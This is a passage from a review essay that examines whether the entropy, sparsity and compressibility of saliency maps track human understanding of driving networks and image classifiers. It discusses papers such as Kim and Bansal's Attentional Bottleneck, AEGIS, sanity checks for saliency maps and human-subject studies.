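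They used the ChauffeurNet data, which has more than 26 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. They measured the average distance between the ten predicted positions and the recorded ones, the distance at the last position, and how much the predicted car overlaps with other road users. To measure sparsity, they computed spatial entropy directly from the attention weights, which already add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the maximum entropy over 2,500 cells is about 7.8.

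The bottleneck produced much sparser maps than ordinary attention. It also made path errors slightly lower than the original ChauffeurNet's, whereas ordinary attention had raised them. This is an achievement, since designers often assume that making a network interpretable means losing some accuracy.

The position code made the maps even sparser and placed the bright areas more accurately on objects, but it also made the path errors slightly larger. Kim and Bansal acknowledge "some tension between sparse maps and motion generation performance".

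### From "sparser" to "more interpretable"

Kim and Bansal describe their maps as "much sparser and thus more interpretable". They infer interpretability from sparsity and report no human test. Their reasoning is that a viewer can more easily connect a sparse map with a particular object, such as a stop sign or a parked car. This is plausible, and their example maps fit it. The maps highlight vehicles ahead when the car slows down, and the narrow gaps between parked cars when it has to pass through them.

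But in their own experiments, entropy improved before the attention lined up well with objects. When they replaced filters that see only one cell with filters of wider reach, the maps became sparser and the paths more accurate, but the attention tended to fall on the regions between objects. A bright patch of empty road between two cars may have low entropy, yet a viewer still has to guess whether it refers to the car on the left, the car on the right or the gap. The position code later improved the alignment with objects.

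Such patches are unsurprising because each cell's features come from a convolutional network with a large receptive field, so they can contain information about a wide area around the cell. A network could therefore combine information about several vehicles in one cell and give that cell a large weight. The map would then highlight only one small square, even though the network was using information from much of the street.

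Kim and Bansal also say they want interpretability so that users can anticipate what the vehicle will do in most scenarios. This is measured understanding, which a forward-simulation study could test. A viewer could predict the vehicle's behaviour better with the sparse map because it points to the stop sign, or worse because it leaves out the cyclist who also affects the path. We can't tell which from the entropy figures.

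Their closest substitute for human judgement is a set of counterfactual scenes. When they removed the vehicles from a scene, the attention moved to a stop sign. When they turned a red light green, the attention moved to the vehicles ahead. The maps therefore respond sensibly to the scene, but these examples don't test whether a viewer could have predicted the car's path from the maps.

### What the map leaves out

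The branch for road layout creates another problem for the entropy comparison. Ordinary attention covers everything the planner receives from the scene, whereas the Attentional Bottleneck covers only what passes through $z$. Lane information also reaches the planner through this branch, which no map shows.

Suppose a planner relies on 50 cells, 40 containing lane geometry and 10 containing other vehicles, and weights them equally. An attention map covering all 50 cells has an entropy of $\ln 50$, or 3.9. If the lane geometry instead reaches the planner by the other route and no longer appears in the map, the entropy falls to $\ln 10$, or 2.3. The planner still uses the same 50 cells and is no simpler, but the map now shows only 10 of them.

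It is unclear how much of the drop in entropy comes from this rerouting. The attention branch also receives the road drawing, and its maps highlight crosswalks and the edges of curved roads, so they still show some of the layout. The bottleneck presumably accounts for some of the sparsity. But Kim and Bansal describe the extra branch as a way to free the attention for specific objects and so make the map sparser, and their trials without it gave dense maps or worse driving, so at least part of the drop must come from the rerouting.

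Leaving out the lanes can be defended, since a passenger already assumes that the car follows them and may only want to know which of the surrounding vehicles it is reacting to. Kim and Bansal draw a comparison with human drivers, who also keep a general picture of the road in mind while they watch particular things. For a viewer who knows that the lanes are missing, the map could be a good way to show what else the car is reacting to. However, its entropy is still not comparable with that of a map meant to include the lanes.

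In some failure cases at intersections, the map has little or no weight on the oncoming lanes. Kim and Bansal say that either the driving network may have failed to consider the lanes or the attention may have failed to explain what the network did. The architecture suggests a third explanation, that the network took the lanes into account through the other branch. An engineer would respond differently to each, because the first is a dangerous fault in the car and the others are faults in the display. Entropy doesn't distinguish between them. If anything, the omission improves the score, because a map without the oncoming lanes has fewer bright cells.

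They faced a similar choice when they also trained the network to predict the movements of other road users, which helps it learn better features. For that task the network would have to attend to every object, and the map would no longer single out the ones that matter for the car's own path. They gave the task a separate attention branch, which kept the main map selective and improved all the measures, including sparsity. The result also shows that the entropy of a map depends strongly on which tasks the designers assign to the part of the network that the map covers.

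### Sparse features, larger maps

Designers can't easily separate lanes from vehicles before an image enters a camera network. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, instead changed the training of TCP, a network that drives from a single front camera in the CARLA simulator. They added a training term meant to produce "sparse and localized feature maps" and called the result DTCP.

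The added term first scales each feature map with a softmax, so that its values add up to 1, and then multiplies them by a factor that is larger for feature maps with stronger average activation. At each position, it takes the largest value across all the feature maps, and it rewards the network when the sum of these values is large. Two equally strong feature maps contribute a total of 1 if they highlight the same place and 2 if they highlight entirely different places. Training therefore pushes each feature map to highlight its own region.

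This can make each feature map more local while the collection covers more of the image. A viewer sees the maps combined into one heatmap, and the published numbers suggest that this heatmap becomes less sparse. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared its highlighted region with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. The averages for all these objects in four simulated towns were as follows:

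| Town | Share of the objects' area that is highlighted, TCP | Same, DTCP | Share of the highlighted area that lies on objects, TCP | Same, DTCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Town02 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Town03 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Town05 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DTCP highlights three to five times as much of the objects' area, which the paper presents as the main evidence of better interpretability. But the share of the highlighted area that lies on objects is unchanged, so the total highlighted area must also have grown roughly three to five times. This figure is approximate because the shares are rounded averages. A map that highlighted the entire frame would score 1, the maximum, in the columns that improved.

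Their comparison with the road surface is consistent with this. They divided the overlap between the highlighted region and the road by the total area the two cover together. This ratio rose from 0.01 to 0.30 in Town01 and from 0.02 to 0.41 in Town03. A map can't reach 0.30 without highlighting at least 30% of the road. Few people would call such a map sparse, though the road may be a reasonable thing for a driving network to look at.

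Mirzaie and Rosenhahn report neither the entropy of the heatmaps nor any other measure of sparsity, so "sparsity" describes the purpose of their training term, not a measured property of the heatmaps. They say that the overlap with roads, road lines and sidewalks supports "human-level interpretability", but they used no participants. Unlike entropy, overlap depends on where the bright area lies. Using it as evidence of interpretability still assumes that people understand a network better when its map covers things they have names for.

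On a set of validation routes, the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 53 to 62 out of 100. The paper takes this as a sign that interpretability and safe driving go together. But it compares only one network before the change with one after it, so any other effect of the training term would also correlate with the score. The paper repeats the driving comparison with another base network, TransFuser, and again finds a higher score, but it compares heatmaps only for TCP.

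They also correlate the total amount of saliency with the steering command. For one of the network's two steering outputs, the correlation was −0.22 in TCP and +0.12 in DTCP. They read the positive sign as evidence that the network attends to relevant cues. This reading is hard to justify, because the sign of a steering command only indicates whether the steering is left or right, and TCP has the stronger correlation.

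### When the picture and the number disagree

Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, did measure sparsity, but the result did not match what they saw. They studied traffic-sign classifiers, which are a component of a driving system and not driving networks in the sense used so far. They asked whether pruning, the removal of a network's less important weights, improves saliency maps. They expected a pruned network to rely on fewer features and so produce sparser maps that people find easier to understand.

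One paper trained networks on an American and a German collection of sign images and removed 10 to 20% of the weights, either before or after training. It then made saliency maps with three gradient methods and measured their sparsity with the Gini index. The results are given as differences from an ordinary unpruned network, so a positive number means a sparser map.

Pruning rarely made the maps sparser. For networks pruned after training on the American signs, sparsity changed by between −0.01 and +0.01. Pruning before training made the maps less sparse, by 0.04 to 0.25. On the German signs, the changes ranged from −0.04 to 0.00. Suwal and colleagues nevertheless list improved sparsity among their main findings. They are more careful when discussing the numbers, where they say that pruning "does not simply increase attribution sparsity" but makes the explanations more relevant.

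The researchers conclude from the look of the maps that pruning makes explanations more "human-comprehensible". In their example images of a pedestrian sign, the maps of the pruned networks trace the outline of the figure, while those of the ordinary network are noisy. The researchers judged the maps themselves, knowing which network had produced each one, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that visual judgements of saliency maps are biased.

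The disagreement has two possible explanations. The maps may have become clearer in a way the Gini index does not measure, for instance because the same amount of brightness moved from scattered specks to a connected outline. This is quite possible, since the index does not depend on how brightness is arranged, and it would count against using sparsity as a stand-in for human judgement. Alternatively, the maps may have barely changed, and the researchers saw in a few examples the improvement they had predicted. A test with viewers who did not know which network produced each map could have shown which explanation was right.

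Their faithfulness test gives somewhat stronger support for pruning. They removed the pixels that a map ranked highest, filled the gaps with estimates from the surrounding pixels and recorded how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster for most of the pruned networks, which could mean that their maps found the important pixels more reliably. But pruned networks may also cope less well with altered images of any kind, which is a general difficulty with using such a test to compare different networks.

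### Attention trained to look right

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied CIL++, a network that drives from camera images in the CARLA simulator. It uses a transformer, which combines information from different parts of the images according to attention weights. They found that the network's attention maps were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly, so during training they penalised the difference between its attention and a mask that marks vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders.

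This improved the driving a great deal when training data were scarce. With 14 hours of data, the share of routes the car completed rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours, it rose only from 70% to 73%, though the car committed fewer infractions. Porres and colleagues describe the new maps as more intuitive and show a few examples where attention follows the outlines of cars and pedestrians. They did not measure the maps' sparsity or test them with human participants.

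Spatial entropy would have added little here. The mask spreads its weight over certain objects, so its entropy depends on how much of the view those objects fill, and a network that has learned to match the mask will produce an attention map with about the same entropy. An engineer would mostly learn from it whether the penalty had worked. The penalty also applies to only one layer of the transformer, and in a standard transformer each position's features can bypass the attention through a shortcut, so the attention map may not show what the network uses.

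*AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human gaze to guide a driving network's attention. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality simulator while the headset recorded where they looked, which gave 1.2 million frames. The team trained one network to predict this gaze, then trained a driving network to control the throttle and brake by trial and error. At the start of the driving network's training, they penalised attention that differed from the predicted gaze. For comparison, they trained one driving network without the penalty ("Vanilla") and another that began by copying the human drivers' actions ("BC", for behaviour cloning).

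They also computed spatial entropy, using a grid of only 4 by 4 cells over the image. The table lists it beside two other results: the correlation between the network's attention and the predicted human gaze, and the success rate, which is the share of drives without a collision in a simulated town that the network had not seen in training.

| | AEGIS | BC | Vanilla | Predicted human gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
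| Spatial entropy, left turn | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.872 |
| Spatial entropy, car following | 0.869 | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.923 |
| Correlation with gaze, left turn | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 | |
| Correlation with gaze, car following | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24 | |
| Success rate, left turn | 65% | 23% | 33% | |
| Success rate, car following | 62% | 46% | 18% | |

The paper does not state the scale of the entropies. If they are fractions of the maximum for 16 cells, which seems likely, the attention in the left-turn task covers about 12 effective cells in AEGIS and 14.5 in Vanilla, a modest difference on a very coarse grid. On such a grid, the result also depends on where objects lie. A saliency map that highlights only a car has zero entropy if the car is in the middle of one cell, but the entropy of four equally bright cells if the car is at the corner where four cells meet.

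Zhuang and colleagues point out that spatial entropy measures how scattered attention is but doesn't show whether it is on the critical object. In their data, when following a car, BC has almost the same entropy as human gaze (0.928 against 0.923), but it attends less to cars and more to the sky.

The AEGIS paper is less clear about which entropy value is desirable. It defines a network as more interpretable if its attention is closer to human attention, but it treats an entropy below the human value as better, on the grounds that the network has filtered out irrelevant objects. These goals can conflict. In the car-following task, AEGIS has an entropy well below that of the human gaze, which is too low if the goal is similarity. In the left-turn task its entropy is slightly above the human value, and the paper counts both as good results.

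Of the six papers, only this one includes people's opinions of the finished networks. Zhuang and colleagues showed 80 people videos of the three networks and asked them to rank the videos by how easy they were to understand, how well they met expectations, and how safe and reliable the driving seemed. AEGIS had the best average rank and the lowest entropy. The paper therefore has the data needed to test the proxy, an entropy and a human rating for the same networks, but the team does not compare them. None of the six papers uses the compressed size of its maps as a measure.

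The comparison would not have shown much with only three networks, since the one with the lowest entropy would rank first by chance one time in three. AEGIS also differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of entropy. Its attention is more like a human's and falls more often on cars, and it crashes less. The videos showed the driving together with the maps, and people may well find a car easier to understand when it brakes at the right moment. The team trained each type of network five times and used the resulting 15 networks to relate reward to similarity with human gaze. The relation was statistically significant in the left-turn task but not in the car-following task. With human ratings of all 15, the team could have related entropy to those ratings in the same way.

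The survey also measured only rated interpretability, which can miss how useful a map is. In the town where it trained, Vanilla completed 71% of its left turns, the same as AEGIS, but its map for one example there highlighted the sidewalk and not the oncoming car. In the new town, Vanilla's success rate fell to 33% and AEGIS's only to 65%. If the map was faithful, it was valuable because it gave an engineer good reason to expect the drop, but someone asked to rank maps by how well they met expectations would probably still put it last.

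## Tests of the metrics without human participants

Only studies with human participants can show whether low entropy goes with human understanding. Without participants, researchers can still test whether a metric's score changes when they ruin the network, whether the metric ranks maps consistently across images, and whether a map that explains nothing can score well.

### Maps that ignore the network

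In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. After each stage they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that shows what the trained network relied on should change a great deal.

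Randomising the network's weights changed the gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps. Guided Backprop, a gradient map that drops negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. For integrated gradients, which adds up gradients while the image fades in from black, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the map still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph.

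A map can look tidy without any learned weights because much of its structure comes from the image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter, sets negative outputs to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter outputs around it are above zero. This pattern is the same across a plain area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even if the filter is random. The map resembles the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. On a road scene, an edge detector would pick out lane lines, kerbs and the outlines of cars and leave the tarmac and sky dark, which many viewers would accept as an explanation of the steering.

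Suppose a program ignores the driving network and draws a soft round spot near the middle of every frame, at the vanishing point where the lane lines of a straight road converge. If the spot is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, its effective number of positions is $2\pi e \cdot 5^2 \approx 427$, less than 1% of a frame of 224 by 224 pixels. The map therefore has low spatial entropy and compresses to a small file. It also looks sensible, since drivers watch the road ahead. If a researcher randomises the network's weights, the car leaves the road, but the map and all its scores stay the same.

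The randomisation test would catch this program, but it would miss a related fault. Suppose a real network has learned to attend to the vanishing point in every frame. Randomising its weights changes the map, so the network passes the test. Yet its original map looks the same whether or not a pedestrian is in the road, so a viewer cannot use it to predict braking.

The outcome can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the test to networks that find and label objects in an image, a task closer to driving. A smoothed form of Guided Backprop passed on one detector, whose map turned to noise when its weights were random, but failed on another. A map method that passes on one driving network therefore still needs testing on others.

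Hedström and colleagues have built entropy into the test itself. Their version, as *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives it, measures the relative rise in a map's histogram entropy $\xi$ when the weights become random:

$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

The intuition, according to *REPEAT* (2024), is that a random network's maps should be mostly random and so have high entropy, while a trained network's maps should be more focused. The vanishing-point program correctly scores zero. Comparing trained and random weights is a more defensible use of entropy than comparing two different networks, because the method and the architecture stay fixed. But entropy does not depend on position, so the score is also zero if random weights only move a bright spot from the pedestrian to the sky.

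### Consistency from one image to the next

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested metrics of faithfulness, but not entropy, sparsity or file size. Their results are still relevant here because Samek and colleagues used one such faithfulness metric, their perturbation test, to support their argument for small files. The test replaces the highest-ranked regions first.

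The team used one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and made maps for 10,000 test images with four methods and an edge detector. They ranked the methods on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed across images. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which had ranked low fairly consistently on that metric.

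The results also depended on small choices in the procedure. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered the figure from 0.48 to 0.22 and changed which method came first. The researchers also tested faithfulness by removing the least relevant pixels first, which should barely change a good map's score. The edge detector was among the best methods on this test, even though it ignores the network.

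Tomsett and colleagues stress that tests on one network can show only that these metrics can be unreliable, not that they are unreliable in general. Samek and colleagues used larger images and replaced whole regions, so their result may be more reliable. But their perturbation test is a less reliable standard for judging file size than it first appears.

Entropy and file size might well do better on the same test of agreement, because they need no replacement colours and one method produced the smallest PNG file for almost every image in Samek and colleagues' data. That would show only that they are reliable, which is necessary for a valid metric but not sufficient, because a metric can consistently measure the wrong thing. For example, the vanishing-point map has the same entropy in every frame.

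### How entropy ranks dummy maps

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 metrics, including complexity metrics, on nine saliency map methods and three dummies. They used two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a third on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. One dummy gave every pixel a random brightness, another was an edge detector, and the third was the same Gaussian blob in the centre of every image.

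The complexity metrics consistently ranked the blob poorly, which Stassin and colleagues attribute to its large size. A narrow blob, like the spot at the vanishing point, would score well and explain just as little, so the poor ranking doesn't show that the metrics can identify uninformative maps. Stassin and colleagues set no expected rank for the random map or the edge detector, because the random map's complexity varies and the edge detector's depends on the image.

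If each pixel's brightness in the random map is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the effective number of positions is about 82% of the pixels and the Gini index is about one third, so the map is far from sparse. But a map with one white pixel in a random place is equally uninformative, and it gets the best possible score on both measures. Entropy and the Gini index can therefore be used to detect uninformative maps only when those maps are spread out.

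The study also measured agreement between the metrics with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two metrics rank the methods identically. For spatial entropy and the Gini index, τ was between 0.94 and 1.0, so reporting both adds little, at least in a comparison like this one. Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the complexity metrics and the faithfulness metrics, but with only 12 methods and a correction for many comparisons, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected.

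No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummies low on every network and dataset. The random map scored well on the metric based on Adebayo and colleagues' test because it comes out different each time, whether or not the weights change.

### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

The near-perfect agreement between entropy and the Gini index does not always hold. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) computed both, along with histogram entropy and JPEG compressibility, for six saliency map methods on six image classifiers.

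Their own method, ERIG, is a form of integrated gradients. Such methods go from a black image to the real one in small steps, here 200. At step $k$ the network's output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$, and the method divides this change among the pixels with weights $w_i$ that depend on the gradient $g$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k} w_i\big(g^{(k)}\big)\,\delta f^{(k)}$$

Ordinary integrated gradients (IG) makes the weights roughly proportional to $g_i$. An earlier variant, IDGI, makes them proportional to $g_i^2$, so a few large gradients take most of the weight. ERIG uses

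$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where a larger temperature $\tau$ spreads the weight more evenly.

At each step, ERIG chooses the weights with the *highest* entropy that still favour pixels with large gradients, so that it does not follow every random spike. Its finished maps nevertheless have the lowest spatial and histogram entropy on all six networks, and the smallest JPEG files on five. If ERIG minimised the entropy of its maps, as its name suggests, their low entropy would show only that the optimisation had worked.

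These results are for one network, ResNet101. Blur IG starts from a blurred image, Guided IG follows a path that avoids large gradients, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of the image. Overlap compares the highlighted area with the outline of the object. The insertion score is higher if the network's confidence recovers quickly when pixels are revealed from highest-ranked to lowest.

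| Method | Spatial entropy (share of maximum) | Histogram entropy (bits) | JPEG size (share of raw) | Gini | Overlap with object | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.875 | 4.23 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| IDGI | 0.891 | 4.53 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Guided IG | 0.998 | 4.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Blur IG | 0.998 | 5.67 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| IG | 0.998 | 5.94 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
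| SmoothGrad | 0.997 | 6.68 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Myana and colleagues attribute the disagreement between entropy and the Gini index to how the maps look. IDGI's maps have a few extreme spikes, which raise the Gini index, but the values between the spikes fluctuate. ERIG's maps have no such spikes, and their background varies little.

IG's higher entropy probably also comes partly from how the maps were turned into pictures. The team computed entropy and file size from an 8-bit grey picture of each map, but the Gini index from a separate visualisation. IG's entropy and Gini index cannot describe the same picture. Its entropy is 0.998 of the maximum, which on an image of 224 by 224 pixels means that the score is spread almost evenly over the frame. A map that even has a Gini index of at most about 0.23, but the one reported for IG is 0.70. IG's scores are both positive and negative.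 If the grey picture runs from black for the lowest score to white for the highest, a score of zero comes out mid-grey, and the whole empty background counts as highlighted. ERIG and IDGI have mostly positive scores, so their backgrounds would come out nearly black. The same scaling would hide the even layer of weight that ERIG gives to all pixels, which may explain how high-entropy steps add up to a low-entropy picture.

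In the paper's appendix, the team compares these measures with LINV, its own noise metric, to test whether any of them can stand in for it. One version of LINV applies a small filter that responds to pixel-to-pixel noise in the map, estimates the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and reports $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$, so higher values mean a cleaner map. None of the concentration measures ranks the methods in the same order as LINV. SmoothGrad has the highest histogram entropy and the largest files on every network, yet by LINV its maps are cleaner than those of IG, Blur IG and Guided IG. ERIG and IDGI have similar entropy and file sizes, but on ResNet101 their LINV values are 16.8 and 9.4. Over all 36 combinations of method and network, the rank correlations between LINV and the concentration measures range from 0.36 to 0.66, or from 0.27 to 0.43 without ERIG.

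This counts against the simple argument that noise makes big files, so small files mean little noise. How strongly it does so depends on LINV, which has weaknesses too. LINV doesn't adjust for scale, so dividing every score by 10 raises LINV by 2 although the picture looks the same. It also keeps rising as $\tau$ grows and the weights even out, and would be infinite for a constant map. Myana and colleagues defend it by its correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with two measures of how stable a map is under small changes to the image, but neither measure adjusts for scale. The correlation with the one stability measure that does is only 0.52 to 0.55, and about 0.2 without ERIG. They advise using LINV only alongside measures of faithfulness and location.

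Sparsity, measured by the Gini index, is least reliable as a guide to how well a map locates the object. IDGI has the highest Gini index on five of the six networks and the poorest overlap with the object on all six. SmoothGrad has the lowest Gini index on all six, and on five of them its overlap is second only to ERIG's.

Entropy agrees much better with the insertion score. From the published figures, ranking the six methods by histogram entropy and by insertion score gives a rank correlation between 0.77 and 1.0 on each network. This supports Samek and colleagues' idea that compact maps tend to be faithful. However, the six correlations are far from independent, because the same six related methods were used on every network.

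Driving researchers keep the map method fixed when they compare networks. In the same data, histogram entropy ranks the network DeiT3 first or second and MobileNetV4 fifth or sixth whichever method makes the maps, but it ranks EVA-02 third with ERIG and last with Guided IG. So changing the map method barely moves the networks at the top and bottom of the ranking, but it reorders the middle. Driving researchers who find a modest difference in entropy should at least check it with another method.

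A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on a few pixels. In the experiments that varied $\tau$, faithfulness and overlap were best near $\tau = 3$ and got worse in both directions, so a designer who kept lowering $\tau$ to concentrate the maps would eventually have made them worse.

### When the proxy becomes the target

A designer can also improve a sparsity score without changing the network. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, multiplied a map's scores by a constant and then applied a softmax. A larger constant makes the map sparser but doesn't affect the network's decision. As with squaring the scores, the order of the pixels stays the same, so any test that removes or reveals pixels in that order returns the same result.

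Training a network for sparse maps, as Kim and Bansal did, is less superficial because it changes the network itself, but sparser maps may not be what people need. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a designer picks a model by the wrong proxy, using tabular data rather than images. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets and 250 small neural networks on a fourth, and kept only models above a set accuracy. Their four proxies were the number of nodes in a tree, the average length of a path through it, the number of features it uses, and the number of features on a path. For the neural networks, they computed these from small trees that imitate the network near a given input.

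They then treated one proxy as the true measure of interpretability and checked where the best model by that measure ranked under another proxy. For some pairs of proxies, that model ranked far down, so a designer who relied on the wrong proxy would have passed it over. All four proxies are reasonable measures of simplicity, like entropy, the Gini index and file size.

In another simulation, Lage and colleagues found that computing the right measure on only a small sample of data points could identify better models than computing the wrong proxy precisely. For driving, this suggests that testing people's understanding on a few dozen clips could be more useful than computing the entropy of a million frames. The simulation makes the human test look more reliable than it is, though, because its only source of error was the choice of data points. In a pilot study with crowd workers, the team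 found that people differed too much from one another for the search to be worthwhile.

They had more success with machine-learning researchers, who worked out a tree's prediction while the computer timed them. An algorithm used the times to choose which tree to show next. It settled on trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for mushroom data, and on trees with the fewest features for census data. So the proxy that matched human speed changed with the data, even though the task and the kind of model stayed the same. This may not hold for saliency maps, but it would be unwise to assume that a metric that works on empty highways also works at city junctions.

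The usual reply is that a proxy can be useful without being fully trusted. Human studies are expensive, as Gomez and colleagues point out, and a team with 500 candidate networks cannot show them all to drivers, but it could use entropy to discard most of them and test the rest with people. Lage and colleagues similarly write that proxies "may be a good starting point", although their own pipeline filtered by accuracy and left participants to judge interpretability.

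A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose that entropy and understanding have a correlation of 0.5 across the 500 networks and that both follow a bell curve. The network with the best entropy would then be about 3 standard deviations better than average on entropy, but its expected understanding would be only about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. That network is good but probably not the best, and a shortlist of 50 is more likely to include the best one than a single pick is.

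Shortlisting networks by the entropy and compressibility of their saliency maps helps only if these metrics correlate with human judgement. If the correlation is zero, the filter picks at random. If the sparsest maps are sparse because they leave out things the network uses, the filter discards the networks people would have understood best, and a study of the remaining networks would not reveal this. A careful team would therefore cut only the networks with the most diffuse maps, and would include a few of the rejected networks in the human study to check what the filter discards. It would also run the randomisation test first, because a map that does not depend on the network's weights can be discarded whatever its entropy.

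## Experiments comparing metric scores with human understanding

To test whether entropy correlates with understanding, a researcher must measure both the entropy of a set of saliency maps and how well people who see those maps perform on a task that requires understanding the network. Kares and colleagues did this. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether people learn anything from saliency maps, or had compared human performance with other metrics.

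### What people learn from saliency maps

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set up an experiment in which they knew roughly what each network relied on. They trained classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into it. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in the others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. A network could learn to use the caption, the object, or both. To find out which, they tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly.

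They then showed maps of two of these networks to 50 crowd workers. For each class and map method, a worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. The workers correctly identified which of the two was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, the network trained with correct captions relied more on the picture, but the workers thought the caption mattered more.

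The two map methods were integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Workers never got the right answer from both at once, so one bad method can't explain the failure. Kim and colleagues did not compute entropy. But a caption fills only a narrow strip of the picture, so a map concentrated on it would have low entropy even if the network hardly used the caption.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a slightly better result. They asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in a photograph. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs, some of which the network had classified correctly and some incorrectly. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, and this half predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest.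 The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which had produced the smallest files and the best perturbation scores in the comparison by Samek and colleagues. Even so, the maps added less than six percentage points. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested only this method, so one that produces larger files might have done worse or just as well.

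An effect this small makes it hard to validate any metric. If good maps add about six points, the difference between two reasonable maps may be three points or less. A researcher would need about 4,200 answers per group to reliably detect a difference between 57% and 60%. With 14 predictions per person, as in this study, that is about 300 people per group, even if we treat all answers as independent.

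Kares and colleagues summarise three studies that compared metrics with human performance before their own. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) and *HIVE* (Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) looked at localisation metrics, which measure how well a map's bright area matches the object in the picture. In both studies, these metrics did not indicate how well people could use the maps to judge whether a prediction was correct. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) found that faithfulness metrics did not indicate how well people could anticipate a classifier's output.

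The localisation result is less surprising given that a saliency map can highlight the right object even when the label is wrong. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, its map may still fall on the animal and so score well on localisation. A viewer who sees the animal highlighted may then accept the wrong label.

None of these results concern entropy, so they do not show that it fails too, but they do make it a less likely stand-in for human judgement. Localisation metrics use the position of the bright area and faithfulness metrics use the network's response, whereas entropy uses neither. Entropy is most likely to work if simplicity itself helps viewers.

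### Three map methods on one classifier

Kares and colleagues tested this possibility, among other things. They used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each participant saw maps made with only one of three methods: Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation (which Adebayo and colleagues call Guided Backprop) or LIME. LIME divides a picture into patches, hides different combinations of them, and uses the changes in the output to work out which patches mattered.

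The participants were graduates in information or communication technology. For each class, they looked at three pictures with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class's pictures the network classifies correctly. They then saw six more pictures of the class without maps and predicted which the network would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction with the maps and their trust in the maps and the classifier. The analyses cover 166 people, or about 55 per method.

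Before collecting data, the team predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best on both ratings and performance, because they believed human vision favours edges over surfaces. They dropped this prediction after finding the literature on edges more divided than they first thought. The main results are given below. The averages for the second and third methods are calculated from the published differences.

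| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Spatial entropy | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| "Sparseness" | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

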